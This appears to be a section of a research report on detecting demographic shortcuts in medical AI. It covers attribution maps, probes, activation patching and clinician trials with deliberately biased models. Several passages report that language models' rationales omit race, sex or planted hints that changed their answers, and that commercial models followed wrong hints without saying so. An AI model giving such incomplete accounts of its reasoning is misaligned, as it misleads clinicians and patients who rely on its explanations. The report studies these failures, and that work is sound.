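The experiment would start with a model that passes the image-swap test and X-rays whose accompanying text omits race, sex and age. Researchers would then generate a second version of each X-ray that shows the same disease but signs of the opposite sex. Sex is a better starting point than race because radiologists can see its signs and so check the edit, whereas the signal for race has no clear location. As a control, researchers would make a third version with the same image generator but leave the sex unchanged.

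The model would answer several times for each version, with a rationale each time. Researchers should ask for reasoning before the answer in some runs and for an explanation after it in others, because the order can affect both the answer and the rationale. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that reasoning first often makes models less accurate on medical image questions. If sex changed a net 4 answers in every 100 pairs, similar to DeepSeek's result in emergency triage, researchers would need about 2,500 X-rays to get 100 changes attributable to sex. They could then count how many rationales cite sex as a reason.

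Finally, the researchers would ask the model directly for each patient's sex. If it answered correctly but its rationales rarely cited sex when sex had changed the diagnosis, an inability to state the patient's sex would not explain the omission. If its answers were no better than chance but its diagnoses still changed with the edit, asking for a more detailed rationale would be unlikely to reveal the shortcut.

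## Do attribution maps and internal probes show what rationales omit?

Researchers can examine the calculation that produced a model's answer instead of relying on the model's own account of it. They can map the parts of an image that most affected a prediction, alter the image until the prediction changes, or read and edit the numbers inside the model. These methods don't require written output, so some also work on image classifiers.

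### How an attribution map is computed

A trained classifier is in effect a long formula that turns pixel values into a score. The simplest attribution map uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. A program computes this for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network and displays the largest values as bright spots:

importance of a pixel = size of (change in score ÷ small change in the pixel)

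A gradient map can miss a pixel that affected the score. Suppose a hospital tag on an X-ray adds 2 points to the score per unit of brightness, up to a brightness of 0.5, and nothing beyond that. A tag with a brightness of 1 adds 1 point to the score, but its gradient is zero, so the map doesn't highlight it.

A method called integrated gradients corrects this. It starts from a baseline, often a black image, and gradually brightens it into the real X-ray, averaging the gradient along the way:

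importance of a pixel = (pixel value − baseline value) × average gradient along the path

The tag's gradient is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 1, so the tag gets credit for the 1 point it added.

An attribution map gives one number per pixel, so it shows which areas of the image influenced the model's prediction but not which features of those areas mattered. A bright patch over the collarbone could mean that the model responded to bone density, shoulder height, image exposure or a fine texture, and the viewer has to guess which.

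### COVID-19 classifiers that relied on markers

Attribution maps had one of their clearest successes early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Many developers had trained classifiers on COVID-19 X-rays from one source and other X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way, using 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 images from one US hospital. On X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

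The team then computed maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline X-rays instead of using one black image. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark left and right, arrows, and the image's edges. In one COVID-19 X-ray, only the diaphragm stood out.

Next, the team trained an image generator to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and vice versa. The generator changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of disease. It also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. Such a generator learns how two sets of images differ, but a classifier may not use those differences, so the team ran the altered images through the classifiers. The classifiers reliably gave them the opposite diagnosis.

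Finally, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the text markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million in the image without the disease and divided them by about 280 in the image with it. Moving the shoulders to the top of an image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 set, multiplied the odds by about 700. Swapping or moving random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. The published numbers come from individual images, so they don't measure the average effect.

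The edits are stronger evidence than the maps, which the researchers used mainly to decide what to edit. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports maps that highlight the lungs but also monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations, which it describes only as possible shortcuts.

The markers and shoulders were visible in specific parts of the image. DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could identify patients' sex from images taken at outside hospitals. A classifier could therefore use sex as a shortcut that still works at a new hospital, so an ordinary accuracy test there would miss it. The study did not establish whether its COVID-19 classifiers used this shortcut.

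### Maps tested on planted shortcuts

To test how reliable such maps are, researchers need models with known shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, created such models by altering the training images. One task was to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, and another was to grade knee arthritis. The team added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to every training image in one category, which for the hand X-rays was children who had not reached puberty.

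The researchers then confirmed that the models had learned the shortcut. They added the tag, stripe or blur to images that a model had placed in other categories. They counted the model as reliant on the shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched to the planted category, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

They compared maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They calculated three scores:

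- The known-signal score compares a reliant model's map of an image containing the shortcut with an ideal map that marks only the shortcut. A high score is good.
- The unknown-signal score compares the maps of a reliant and a normal model on images without the shortcut. A high score is bad, because the flawed model's maps look normal.
- The false-alarm score compares the maps of a normal and a reliant model on images containing the shortcut. A high score is bad, because the map would cast suspicion on a model that ignores the shortcut.

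The table gives the scores for hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients computed on many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values during the backward pass.

| Method | Known signal: tag | Known signal: blur | Unknown signal: tag | Unknown signal: blur | False alarm: tag | False alarm: blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
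| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

All four methods located the tag reasonably well when the image contained it, but none located the blur. Knee X-rays gave the same pattern, with known-signal scores of 0.47 to 0.76 for the tag and 0.13 to 0.31 for the blur. However, an appendix table gives inconsistent scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same blur comparison on hands, under a different label and without explanation. The team's conclusions match the lower scores.

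False alarms, in which a map highlights a tag the model ignores, are the more serious problem. Adebayo and colleagues compared normal models' maps of tagged hand X-rays with the ideal map of the tag and found similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. For the plain gradient, the similarity was 0.56 in models that ignored the tag and 0.65 in models that relied on it. In a third task, identifying dog breeds, it was higher in the models that ignored the tag (0.76) than in those that relied on it (0.71). A tag has sharp edges and strong contrast, so the map may highlight it whether or not the model uses it.

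The unknown-signal scores are harder to interpret. Every method except guided backpropagation scored below 0.4 on hand X-rays, so the flawed models' maps looked different from the normal models' maps. But an engineer who receives one trained model has no normal model to compare it with, and wouldn't know what a strange map meant.

An attribution map also cannot mark something that is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an example from outside medicine, in which a network learned to rely on a coloured or patterned patch planted in its training pictures and then mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A map of one of these misclassified sheep pictures couldn't reveal the cause, because the patch wasn't there. A map would fail in the same way if a classifier that relies on chest drains missed a collapsed lung in a patient without a drain.

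### Whether people notice the flaw

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted signal. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other.

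Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or the results of a concept test. In a concept test, researchers supply example images of a feature, such as a tag, and measure how strongly the model's score for a category depends on that feature. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
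|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Of the explanations, only the concept test led participants to reject the flawed model, and only when they had been given a warning. The explanations did lower the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 means participants were undecided, and those who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3.

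The concept test can also miss shortcuts. In the hand X-rays, it detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the flawed and normal models gave results too similar to reveal the flaw.

### Why race is more like the blur than the tag

Adebayo and colleagues did not test race, but evidence about the signal for race in chest X-rays suggests that maps would show it poorly. The signal persisted when researchers blacked out any one of nine squares, and when images had lost all recognisable shapes. Like the blur, it is a property of texture or brightness over a wide area, whereas a tag is a small object with edges. The planted blur was confined to the background, but the signal for race also appears in the lungs.

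Suppose a pneumonia classifier responds both to cloudiness in the lungs and to a lung texture that differs by race. An attribution map would highlight the lungs whichever feature drove the prediction. A radiologist would probably find the map reassuring, because pneumonia appears in the lungs.

### Comparing the maps of several models

A newer method doesn't require anyone to interpret a single map. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* describes OSCAR, which tests whether a disease model concentrates on the same regions as a model trained to predict sex. It works in four steps:

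1. Researchers train two more models on data in which disease is equally common in both sexes. One predicts the disease and the other predicts sex.
2. They compute maps for all three models on the same test images and divide each map into squares.
3. They rank the squares by importance in each image, then take the median rank of each square for each model.
4. They check whether the audited model's ranking resembles the sex model's ranking more than the balanced disease model can explain.

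The last step uses a partial correlation. The researchers predict both rankings from the balanced model's ranking and keep only the errors of those predictions, called residuals:

OSCAR score = correlation (residual ranking of audited model, residual ranking of sex model)

The team trained a classifier on deliberately skewed Stanford data. Of the 5,000 training X-rays with fluid around the lungs, 4,975 showed women, and of the 5,000 without it, 4,975 showed men. The score, which is meant to measure shortcut use, was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. It fell towards zero as the team made the training data more balanced, as such a measure should.

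A linear probe was less informative. In the first type of network, it recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.924 from the most skewed model and 0.909 from the balanced one. In the second type, the difference was larger (0.877 versus 0.758), but the balanced model still encoded sex.

OSCAR was better at detecting the sex shortcut in X-rays than at locating it. The important squares were scattered across the image, perhaps because breast tissue casts a wide shadow. To test whether the locations were useful, the team reduced the influence of the regions linked to sex. In a comparison task with face photographs, this raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 21% to 75% for one network. With chest X-rays, the same network improved only from 26% to 30%, and the other network got slightly worse.

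The method has been shown to work only where the link between sex and disease was far stronger than in most hospital data, and it requires patients' sex to be on record. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) extends it by grouping images with similar shortcut patterns, since an average over the whole dataset can hide a pattern that occurs in only some images. Group membership helped identify images that the model was likely to misclassify. The extended method still tests only an attribute that researchers choose in advance.

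Other methods don't require anyone to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes SpRAy, which sorts many maps into clusters so that a person can inspect each recurring pattern. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides pictures into meaningful segments and tabulates the importance of each, which exposed shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of everyday pictures. Both methods could draw attention to an unexpected chest drain, but they are unlikely to help with a texture that covers the whole image, because it would not form a distinctive pattern or segment.

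### Altering a scan until the prediction changes

A counterfactual image is a scan changed just enough to alter the classifier's prediction. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) argue that these images suit medicine because the relevant information is often in textures and structures, which a highlighted region doesn't describe. Comparing the original scan with the counterfactual can show what changed as well as where.

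*Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* created counterfactual images of the retina with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, guided by the gradients of a disease classifier. To make the classifier classify a healthy retina as diseased, the generator added lesions typical of the disease. These small changes switched the classifier to the intended diagnosis with high confidence, and ophthalmologists and AI researchers judged the images realistic.

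These results suggest that the classifier responds to real signs of disease, but they don't rule out a demographic shortcut. The method is designed to preserve features that identify the patient, such as the pattern of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc. If a classifier inferred a patient's sex from those features, the generator might leave them unchanged and change the diagnosis by adding lesions. A counterfactual image shows one way to change the prediction, and there may be others.

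The generator may also invent changes that affect only one classifier's predictions. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* tested for this in slides of bowel cancer. The researchers altered images to change the predicted status of a genetic feature of the tumour, then gave them to three classifiers built on other image models. All three classifiers' predictions shifted in the intended direction, which is good evidence that the changes weren't peculiar to one model. But the researchers trained all three on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, in which networks can recognise the contributing hospital. If staining predicted the genetic feature in that collection, all three could have learned the same site shortcut.

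Counterfactual images have revealed more about race than attribution maps have. Researchers could name the cues in the generated X-rays, where bones stood out more and collarbones sat lower. However, those images explained a classifier that predicts race. To find a race shortcut in a disease classifier, a viewer would have to notice such changes among the signs of disease and recognise that they are linked to race.

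### Race inside a language model

Researchers can look inside a language model for features that respond to words about race. Ahsan and Wallace had to find such features before they could run their steering experiment, which changed hundreds of answers without any rationale mentioning race. They ran hospital discharge summaries from Black and white patients through two Gemma 2 models, each paired with a sparse autoencoder of about 16,000 latents. For each summary, they recorded the highest value each latent reached, then trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's race from those values.

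Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, but the single most predictive latent identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. These scores are modest, but researchers can look up the passages that activate a latent, which is an advantage over an ordinary probe. In this case, doing so revealed associations that no rationale had. The passages included mentions of preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy, which are more common among Black patients, and the references to cocaine and incarceration that complicated the steering results.

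Standard descriptions of latents can be misleading in medicine. A public database labelled one latent as referring to vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had another language model write new descriptions based on clinical text.

The next experiment tested whether removing race latents would reduce bias. In the simpler task, the models invented a patient with a given condition, and the table gives the share of these patients who were Black.

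| Condition | No change | Prompt against stereotypes | Race latent removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

In more realistic tasks, the models read a patient's hospital record and judged the risk of one of these conditions, or decided whether to give a patient pain medication. Ahsan and Wallace removed all the latents they had linked to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. They measured each model's preference for "yes" over "no" as the difference between the two words' logits, the raw scores the model converts into probabilities. Removing the latents changed this preference by at most 2.9%, and by 1.1% or less in four of the five combinations of model and task.

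This doesn't mean race had no influence. The patient's stated race had shifted the larger model's preference on uterine fibroids by 0.51, and removing the latents reduced that difference by only 0.05. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better. It significantly reduced the difference in four of the five tests, though it overcorrected in the case of cocaine.

So most of race's influence must have come through parts of the model that the race latents didn't capture. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex cases race is mixed up with clinical concepts. If so, an auditor could delete every latent with "race" in its description, see no change in the answer and wrongly conclude that the model ignores race.

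### Copying activations from one prompt to another

Activation patching is a more direct test than probing of whether a model uses the information it encodes. Researchers run a model on one text, save part of its internal activity and insert it while the model processes another text. If the output changes, the inserted activity can influence the output.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, applied this to OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open language model. They asked it to invent patients with conditions such as multiple sclerosis. The model made 94% of these patients female, compared with about 76% of real US patients. The researchers then saved the activity for the word "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted it at the name of the disease, one layer at a time. They scored each layer by how far it closed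 the gap to certainty:

rewrite score = (new probability of "Male" − old probability) ÷ (1 − old probability)

If the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.53, for example, the score would be 0.47 ÷ 0.94, or 0.5.

Information about gender was concentrated in the middle layers of the network. Inserting the gender-related activity at layer 18 and at least doubling its strength made every patient the model invented male, usually without changing the rest of the description much. Activity from the words "prostate cancer" had the same effect and, when amplified enough, even changed "she" to "he" in sentences about nurses and secretaries. Information about race was more spread out, appearing in an early layer and several middle ones. Changing a single layer had less effect than it did for gender, but changing several neighbouring layers together worked better.

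The team also used patching to change the apparent race or gender of patients in 1,000 hospital records of women with anxiety. The model had to judge whether each patient was at risk of depression. For the gender comparison, the team first replaced words such as "she" and "Mrs." with "patient". The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often when patching made a patient female instead of male, and 8.25 points more often when it made her Black instead of white. In one published excerpt, the model's rationale for a "yes" included the anxiety and interest in alternative medicine of a patient it treated as Black.

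When the researchers stated the patient's identity in the prompt instead, the gender difference was almost the same (3.6 points), but the race difference was about half as large (4.3 points, down from 8.25). The model may respond more cautiously to explicit labels. Doubling the strength of the inserted activity could also have exaggerated the effect of race. However, the results varied between the four wordings of the question, with a spread of 5.8 points around the average for race, so the drop in the race difference may only reflect that variation.

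Patching requires access to the model's internal activity, so outside researchers cannot use it on most commercial systems. It also tests only the attribute that the researchers insert.

### Thirteen detectors on the same X-rays

If each method has blind spots, using several together might help. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) compared 13 detectors that need only a model's internal representations and patients' diagnoses and demographic details. The detectors included probes, clustering methods, statistical tests and fairness measures. The team applied them to chest X-ray representations from seven networks for Stanford patients and four for Boston patients.

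An initial check for false alarms ran the detectors on artificial data in which the groups did not differ. Three detectors reported a shortcut every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms but also missed the weakest real differences, which only five detectors found.

The table shows how many detectors flagged each attribute in the X-ray data. The adjusted figures exclude the three detectors that always raise an alarm.

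| Data | Attribute | Of 13 detectors | Of 10, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Sex | 6–8 | 3–5 |
| Stanford | Age, race | 6–7 | 3–4 |
| Boston | Sex | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| Boston | Age, race | 5 | 2 |

None of the Boston results reaches seven. A fourth detector also raised constant false alarms on the largest artificial representations, which had 512 numbers, and those of one network, RAD-DINO, are even larger, with 768. If that detector is also excluded, only one clustering method still flags race in RAD-DINO's Boston representations, so the evidence from this toolkit is weaker than the raw counts suggest.

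The probes flagged sex in nine of the 11 tests but never flagged race. This may be because the toolkit converts each result into a yes or no, so a moderate signal can fall below the cut-off. Cajas and colleagues conclude instead that race is encoded in a more complex way that a linear probe cannot detect. That explanation is less likely, because *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports that linear probes recovered race from Stanford X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78 for RAD-DINO and 0.76 for DINOv2, two of the same networks. An auditor who saw only the toolkit's "no" would wrongly conclude that the networks don't encode race.

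Even a correct positive result from a probe would show only that the model encodes the demographic attribute. Cajas and colleagues describe such encoding as a reason to investigate further, not as proof that a model relies on the attribute or harms anyone.

### Which methods find which shortcuts

The table summarises how the methods compare for an auditor who already suspects a particular shortcut and for one who doesn't.

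| Method | Suspected shortcut | Unsuspected shortcut | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map from one model | Finds small visible marks, misses blur | Only if it is in the image and the viewer recognises it | Frequent for conspicuous objects |
| Comparison with a sex-predicting model | Detected a strong sex shortcut, but could not locate it well | No | Low scores when training data were nearly balanced |
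| Clustered maps | Finds recurring visible patterns | Yes, if visible and local | A person must check each pattern |
| Counterfactual images | Shows visible changes that alter the answer | Sometimes | The generator may change features the model ignores |
| Concept test | Finds a tag or stripe, misses blur | No | None in Adebayo's test |
| Linear probe | Shows encoding, not use | No | Frequent if read as evidence of use |
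| Race latents | Show associations, but miss much of the influence | Can reveal unexpected associations | An association may not affect the answer |
| Activation patching | Shows that an attribute can change the answer | No | Amplified activity may exaggerate the effect |

Having to name the attribute in advance is less of a problem for demographic shortcuts than for others, because race, sex and age are always obvious candidates. It is harder to find the feature through which the attribute affects the prediction, such as a texture, a chest drain or a word in the notes. Clustered maps, counterfactual images and latents can suggest such a feature, but researchers then have to change it and check whether the prediction changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

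## Can clinicians spot a shortcut from the explanation they are shown?

Maps and probes require access to the model and time to test it, but a doctor treating a patient usually has only the prediction and whatever explanation comes with it. Experiments give little support to regulators' hope that doctors would use these explanations to catch a model's mistakes.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

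Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the idea in a randomised study that *JAMA* published in December 2023. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient could have several or none.

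Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* describes a study in which clinicians diagnosed two patients alone, six with an AI model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague who was always right. Three of the six predictions were deliberately biased. The model scored each disease from 0 to 100. The team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also see a heatmap, a kind of attribution map, whenever a score was 50 or higher. The other 231 saw only the scores.

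One biased model gave patients over 80 high scores for pneumonia, and another gave patients with obesity high scores for heart failure. The team had trained the first model to predict age, then presented it to clinicians as a pneumonia model, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heatmaps highlighted bones, which lose density with age, instead of the lungs. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that the second model's heatmaps highlighted body fat. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought these flaws were obvious and expected clinicians to notice them.

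| Help the clinicians received | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Sound model | 75.9% |
| Sound model with heatmap | 77.5% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | about 64% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and adding heatmaps recovered about two of those points. Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. Heatmaps raised accuracy by a similar amount, about 1.6 points, with the sound model, so there is little sign that clinicians used them to tell good predictions from bad ones. Clinicians chose the right treatment 70.3% of the time alone and 55.1% of the time with a biased model, whether or not they saw a heatmap.

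Most of the lost accuracy came from diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have, the error these models encouraged. The trial provides less evidence about models that miss disease in one group. Suppose a model was trained on records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. Many women with heart failure would get scores below 50, and the trial didn't show clinicians heatmaps for scores that low.

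Nearly 67% of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. The participants were also younger than average for their professions, and none were radiologists, who have more experience with X-rays. But even radiologists looking at such a heatmap would have to connect the highlighted bones with age, then decide that age should not have affected the diagnosis so strongly.

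The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which heatmaps also added little. AI predictions raised the neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a SmoothGrad heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

### Orders and flags

A biased model can influence clinicians even when they are told the patient's race. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The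 researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as Black or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

The advice came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The team trained one version on just 2,000 short sentences to recommend calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Some participants received its output as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). Others saw a flag if the model had identified a risk of violence, and no flag otherwise.

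The table gives odds ratios for the clinicians' decisions to call the police, where 1 means no difference.

| Advice | Black compared with white | Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | Model advised police or raised a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Unbiased order | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Biased order | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

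Without advice, clinicians treated the groups alike, although an explicit mention of race may have made them more careful than a name or a voice would have. When given biased orders, they treated the groups differently. An odds ratio of 1.54 would raise a 40% chance of calling the police to 51%.

The evidence that flags prevented the racial difference is weaker than it looks in the table. With biased flags, the 95% confidence interval for race was 0.76 to 1.65, so an effect as large as the one from biased orders remains possible. The evidence that clinicians were less likely to follow flags than orders is stronger, because the intervals for biased orders (1.81 to 4.40) and biased flags (0.57 to 1.33) do not overlap. But clinicians also seemed to follow unbiased flags less than unbiased orders, so a hospital that switched to flags might lose some of the benefit of good advice.

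Adam and colleagues did not test written rationales. A rationale for one diagnosis or treatment probably works more like an order than a flag, since it leads the reader to a conclusion.

### Written explanations of wrong answers

Jabbour's team suggested that text might explain a model's behaviour better than images. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Fool Me Once?*, a study of 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialists. Each person assessed 80 X-rays, 20 with each type of help: a suggested finding alone, or one accompanied by a heatmap, a written explanation, or both. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time.

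Written explanations led participants to rely too much on the model. Adding a heatmap reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful format. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. When the suggested finding was wrong, explanations with mostly correct facts misled participants into agreeing with it.

When a model uses a patient's race as a shortcut, its rationale can omit race and still contain only true statements, as in Ahsan and Wallace's steering experiment. Adding a heatmap might not reveal the shortcut either if it highlights the lungs in a case of suspected pneumonia, since a clinician would expect that.

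Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without help and 7.2 points more than the group that saw a single diagnosis.

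Spitzer and colleagues' other figures give only weak support to their suggestion that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the single diagnosis. They accepted wrong diagnoses more often with the list of five, where they agreed with a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. But GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%), which may explain part of the benefit. When the team included only cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

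The radiologists also paid little attention to whether the reasoning was sound. When the diagnosis was correct, they accepted it 90.8% of the time with a correct step-by-step explanation and 94.0% with an incorrect one. They seem to have judged mainly whether the diagnosis was right, which is sensible for treating the patient but unlikely to expose a model that reaches correct answers for bad reasons.

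References to medical literature can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, then saw the assistant's answer, judged whether its sources supported it and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

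In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so doubts about their first answer could have influenced both that judgement and their decision to switch. Still, the difference is large. Trusting the sources was also reasonable on average, since the assistant was right on 92.9% of questions with a supportive source and 65.8% of those without one.

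Other studies have mixed findings on whether written explanations help people resist a model's errors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that misleading answers greatly reduced the benefit physicians got from a model, and that adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. Outside medicine, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while accurate sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

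The clearest evidence in favour of rationales comes from logic questions in a US law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people recovered from 47.5% of wrong AI answers when they read a model's rationale, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the answer. But a logic puzzle contains everything needed to check the answer. A doctor can check a patient's blood pressure against the record, but the record doesn't show whether the patient's sex influenced the model.

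### Ratings from physicians and the public

Afolabi and colleagues found that commercial models often followed wrong hints without mentioning them. They also asked people to rate the same models' answers. They took 30 health questions from an online forum and had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each write one short answer to every question. Five physicians rated the answers for accuracy, logical consistency, completeness, urgency and potential harm. Ten people without medical training rated how trustworthy, understandable and useful the answers were. Neither group knew which model had written which answer.

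The physicians rated ChatGPT highest on most measures, while the lay readers rated all three models favourably, with little difference between them. For ChatGPT, answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay readers to understand. Physicians flagged invented facts in at most one of the 150 ratings for each model.

These ratings measure the quality of the answers, not their faithfulness. Readers saw no step-by-step reasoning, and the team had planted no influence for them to detect. But ChatGPT almost never acknowledged the hints in the earlier experiment, so a model can earn good ratings from physicians and still leave out what determined its answer.

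### One patient and one rationale

Even a careful reader can learn little about a shortcut from one case. Suppose a patient's sex changes a triage model's answer for 50 of every 1,000 women, and the rationales cite sex in 1.7% of those 50 cases and never in the other 950. The 1.7% is the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4 cited ethnicity when ethnicity changed a loan decision.

Before reading the rationale, a doctor should estimate a 5% chance that the patient's sex changed the model's answer. If the rationale doesn't cite sex, that chance falls only to 4.9%, because the model rarely cites sex even when it changed the answer. If the model cited sex in 90% of those cases, the omission would lower the chance to 0.5%. A doctor can't learn from a single rationale how often the model discloses such influences, and so can't tell how reassuring an omission is.

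Clinicians may struggle to spot a shortcut even after seeing many patients, because patients differ in far more than race or sex. The clinicians in Adam's hotline experiment saw eight calls with advice from the same biased model and still followed its instructions. If a model underestimated the urgency of 14% of women's cases and 10% of men's, a doctor would need to know the correct urgency level for about 1,000 women and 1,000 men to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the difference could be due to the women and men having different illnesses.

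Patients have the same problem. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* found that the models favored doctors with female, Hispanic, South Asian or Black names about as much as they favored a price cut of $7 to $14 per visit. Someone who asks for one recommendation cannot notice an effect of that size.

### Training, warnings and comparisons

Michael Sjoding, the *JAMA* study's senior author, told Live Science that more specific training could help clinicians use AI more effectively. That is plausible, since most participants did not know about systematic bias. But *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which general training was not enough. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six cases with optional access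 to recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per case. The training did not prevent this harm. It may have reduced it, but the study could not test that because it had no untrained group. The planted errors were not demographic, and the course may not have taught physicians to look for the hidden influence of a patient's race or sex.

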